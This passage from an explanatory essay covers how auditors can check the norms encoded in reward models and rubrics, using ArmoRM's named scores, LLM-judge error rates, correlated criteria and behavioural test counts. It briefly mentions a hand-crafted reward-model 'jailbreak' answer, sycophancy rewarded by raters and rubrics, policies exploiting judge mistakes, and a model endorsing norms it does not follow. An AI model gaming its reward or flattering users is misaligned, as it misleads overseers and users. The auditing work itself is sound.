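A feature description is more convincing if it helps someone predict a new score. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* identified the features that most raised or lowered an existing reward model's scores, and presented a "jailbreak" answer written by hand using those features. An auditor could test a norm in the same way by changing only the relevant part of an answer and checking whether the score moves as the description implies. Locating a preference inside the model is less useful by itself. *reward-lens*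 (2026) found that in one Skywork reward model, the score gap between two answers typically reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the layers, but this doesn't identify the norm behind the gap.

### Does a named score measure what its name says?

Named scores seem to remove the need for this detective work. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced, gives each answer 19 scores with names such as honesty, helpfulness and verbosity. The researchers started from an existing reward model, left it unchanged, and added a layer that predicts 19 kinds of rating from its internal representation. A second small network reads the prompt and decides how much each score counts. The reward is

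$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\left(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is one of the scores and $g_i(x)$ is its weight for prompt $x$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The term with $\lambda_i$ corrects for length, because most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity.

This structure didn't make the reward model less accurate. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while an ordinary Llama reward model of the same size scored 83.6. But RewardBench tests the combined reward, and the weights can compensate for an inaccurate individual score, so a good result doesn't show that the honesty score measures honesty.

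The names of ArmoRM's 19 scores reflect where the training ratings came from. Two scores are called helpfulness, one based on ratings from 200 annotators in the United States and the other on ratings from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues kept them apart because the judges had followed different instructions. Five scores are about code and only one is specifically about safety. None is named for fairness, politeness or taking turns. The names are written, but the model learned from ratings what each score means and how much weight it gets.

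Even visible weights can mislead an auditor who overlooks the length correction. Suppose that for some prompt the weights are 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on truthfulness, with corrections $\lambda$ of 0.5 and 0.3. Verbosity then enters the reward with a weight of $-(0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.3)$, or −0.42. An auditor who looked only at the 19 weights would see no negative number and might conclude that length doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues chose the corrections using one dataset, and those corrections may be too strong or too weak elsewhere.

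To check a named score, an auditor needs pairs of answers that differ in one respect. The clinic could write two polite answers of the same length, one of which helps a patient fake an emergency. A valid safety score should be clearly lower for that answer, but nearly the same for warm and blunt versions of the same refusal. If people have already rated the qualities separately, the auditor can instead select pairs that differ widely on one rating and little on the others, provided the reward model wasn't trained on them. Ordinary preference data are much less suitable, because the chosen answer may be safer, clearer and more helpful at once.

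### How consistently does a judge apply a criterion?

A rubric defines its criteria as well as naming them, but an LLM judge usually has to apply them. Findeis and colleagues' experiment on reversed preferences shows how much can depend on the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same principles as GPT-4o but did no better than guessing. Anthropic's Claude models did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, though some accuracy was lost in the transfer.

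These models are old, and current ones follow instructions much better, but the design of the test still matters. On the original preferences, GPT-3.5 Turbo performed about as well with the principles as without them, so its weakness showed only when the principles contradicted its default judgments. Auditors should therefore test a judge on norms that contradict its defaults, especially for a clinic or company whose norms differ from those of most people who write online.

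Language-model judges can also disagree about ordinary features. Revel and colleagues report that some of their 19 labels may vary depending on which language model assigns them. The accuracy of OpenAI's rule-based rewards also depended heavily on the grading model.

Even with written definitions, people need practice and discussion to apply categories consistently. The five annotators of *Value Imprint* held several rounds of discussion and trial coding before they tested their agreement on 200 texts. They reached 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

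Errors by the judge change how much a criterion counts. Suppose a criterion is worth one point, and the judge misjudges 10 percent of compliant answers and 10 percent of violations. On average, a compliant answer earns 0.9 points and a violation earns 0.1, so the criterion is effectively worth 0.8. With an error rate of 30 percent, it is worth only 0.4. Neither figure appears in the rubric. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a policy can also learn to exploit them.

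Many audits of learned norms have the same weakness, because they use language models to name features or label answers. Movva and colleagues keep a feature's description only if a second language model's judgments based on it correlate significantly with the feature over 300 pairs. This removes descriptions that are wrong. But with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would pass, so some remaining descriptions may fit their features only loosely.

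### Why correlated criteria make weights hard to read

Even if every judgment is correct, a weight is hard to interpret when two criteria usually rise and fall together. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimated how 24 features of an answer affected raters' choices in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. The estimates for two of these features, explicit and implicit agreement with the user, were negatively correlated, so data that made one effect look larger made the other look smaller. The researchers warn that both estimates may be unreliable. The other estimates were generally only weakly correlated, so the comparisons were probably sufficient to determine those effects.

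Statisticians measure this problem with the variance inflation factor:

$$V = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of one feature's variation that the other features predict. If it is 0.8, $V$ is 5, and estimating that feature's weight to a given precision takes five times as much data as it would if the feature were unrelated to the others. Revel and colleagues removed features with a factor above 5. This makes the remaining estimates more stable, but a remaining feature's estimated weight may then include the effect of a removed one.

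Weights that developers choose by hand have no statistical uncertainty, but they can mislead auditors when the scores being weighted are correlated. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 0.5 each to "reassures the user" and "sounds warm", and the two scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9. An answer that is one standard deviation more reassuring than average will be, on average, 0.9 standard deviations warmer. Its expected reward rises by $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.95$ of a standard deviation, almost twice what the weight on reassurance suggests. Auditors therefore need the scores of many real answers as well as the list of weights.

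Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four readable features to reward models trained on HH-RLHF: length, toxicity, whether the answer is a refusal, and how closely it relates to the prompt. Performance rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Each feature had a weak effect by itself, but their interactions influenced the learned preferences. Their formula also lets each feature interact with the text, so the weight on refusals doesn't by itself determine how a refusal will score. This is reasonable, because an assistant should refuse to help a patient fake an emergency but not refuse to help her book a checkup.

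### What the text lets an auditor see

Despite these problems, written norms make some faults much easier to find, such as the positive weight on sycophancy in Gemma's version of the constitution-based rubric. They also make omissions easier to find, since an auditor can search all 329 criteria for anything about taking turns and be confident within an hour that nothing is there. It is harder to establish that a norm is missing from a set of ratings, because raters may have applied it without mentioning it and the methods for recovering principles tend to miss rare ones. If a developer lowers the weight on candor in written criteria, an auditor can find the change by comparing two versions of the document, whereas a new batch of ratings could have the same effect without anyone having decided on it.

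None of this establishes what the policy does. Asking the policy doesn't replace testing it, because a model can endorse norms it rarely follows, as the shipping model did with its charter. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains probes to estimate, from a trained model's internal activity, what feedback the model has learned to associate with an output, and then compares the estimate with the true feedback. A mismatch would suggest that the policy has learned something other than what the developers rewarded. As with reward models, though, a match doesn't guarantee that the policy will act on what it has learned.

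Auditors therefore have to observe behavior, and they need the same number of tests whether the norm was written or learned. If the clinic's chatbot handles 300 varied requests for help with queue-jumping and never breaks the norm, the true violation rate on such requests could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a violation. The written norm does help the auditor choose the tests. Because it makes an exception for urgent cases, the auditor can check whether the chatbot helps patients who fake an emergency or refuses patients who really have one.
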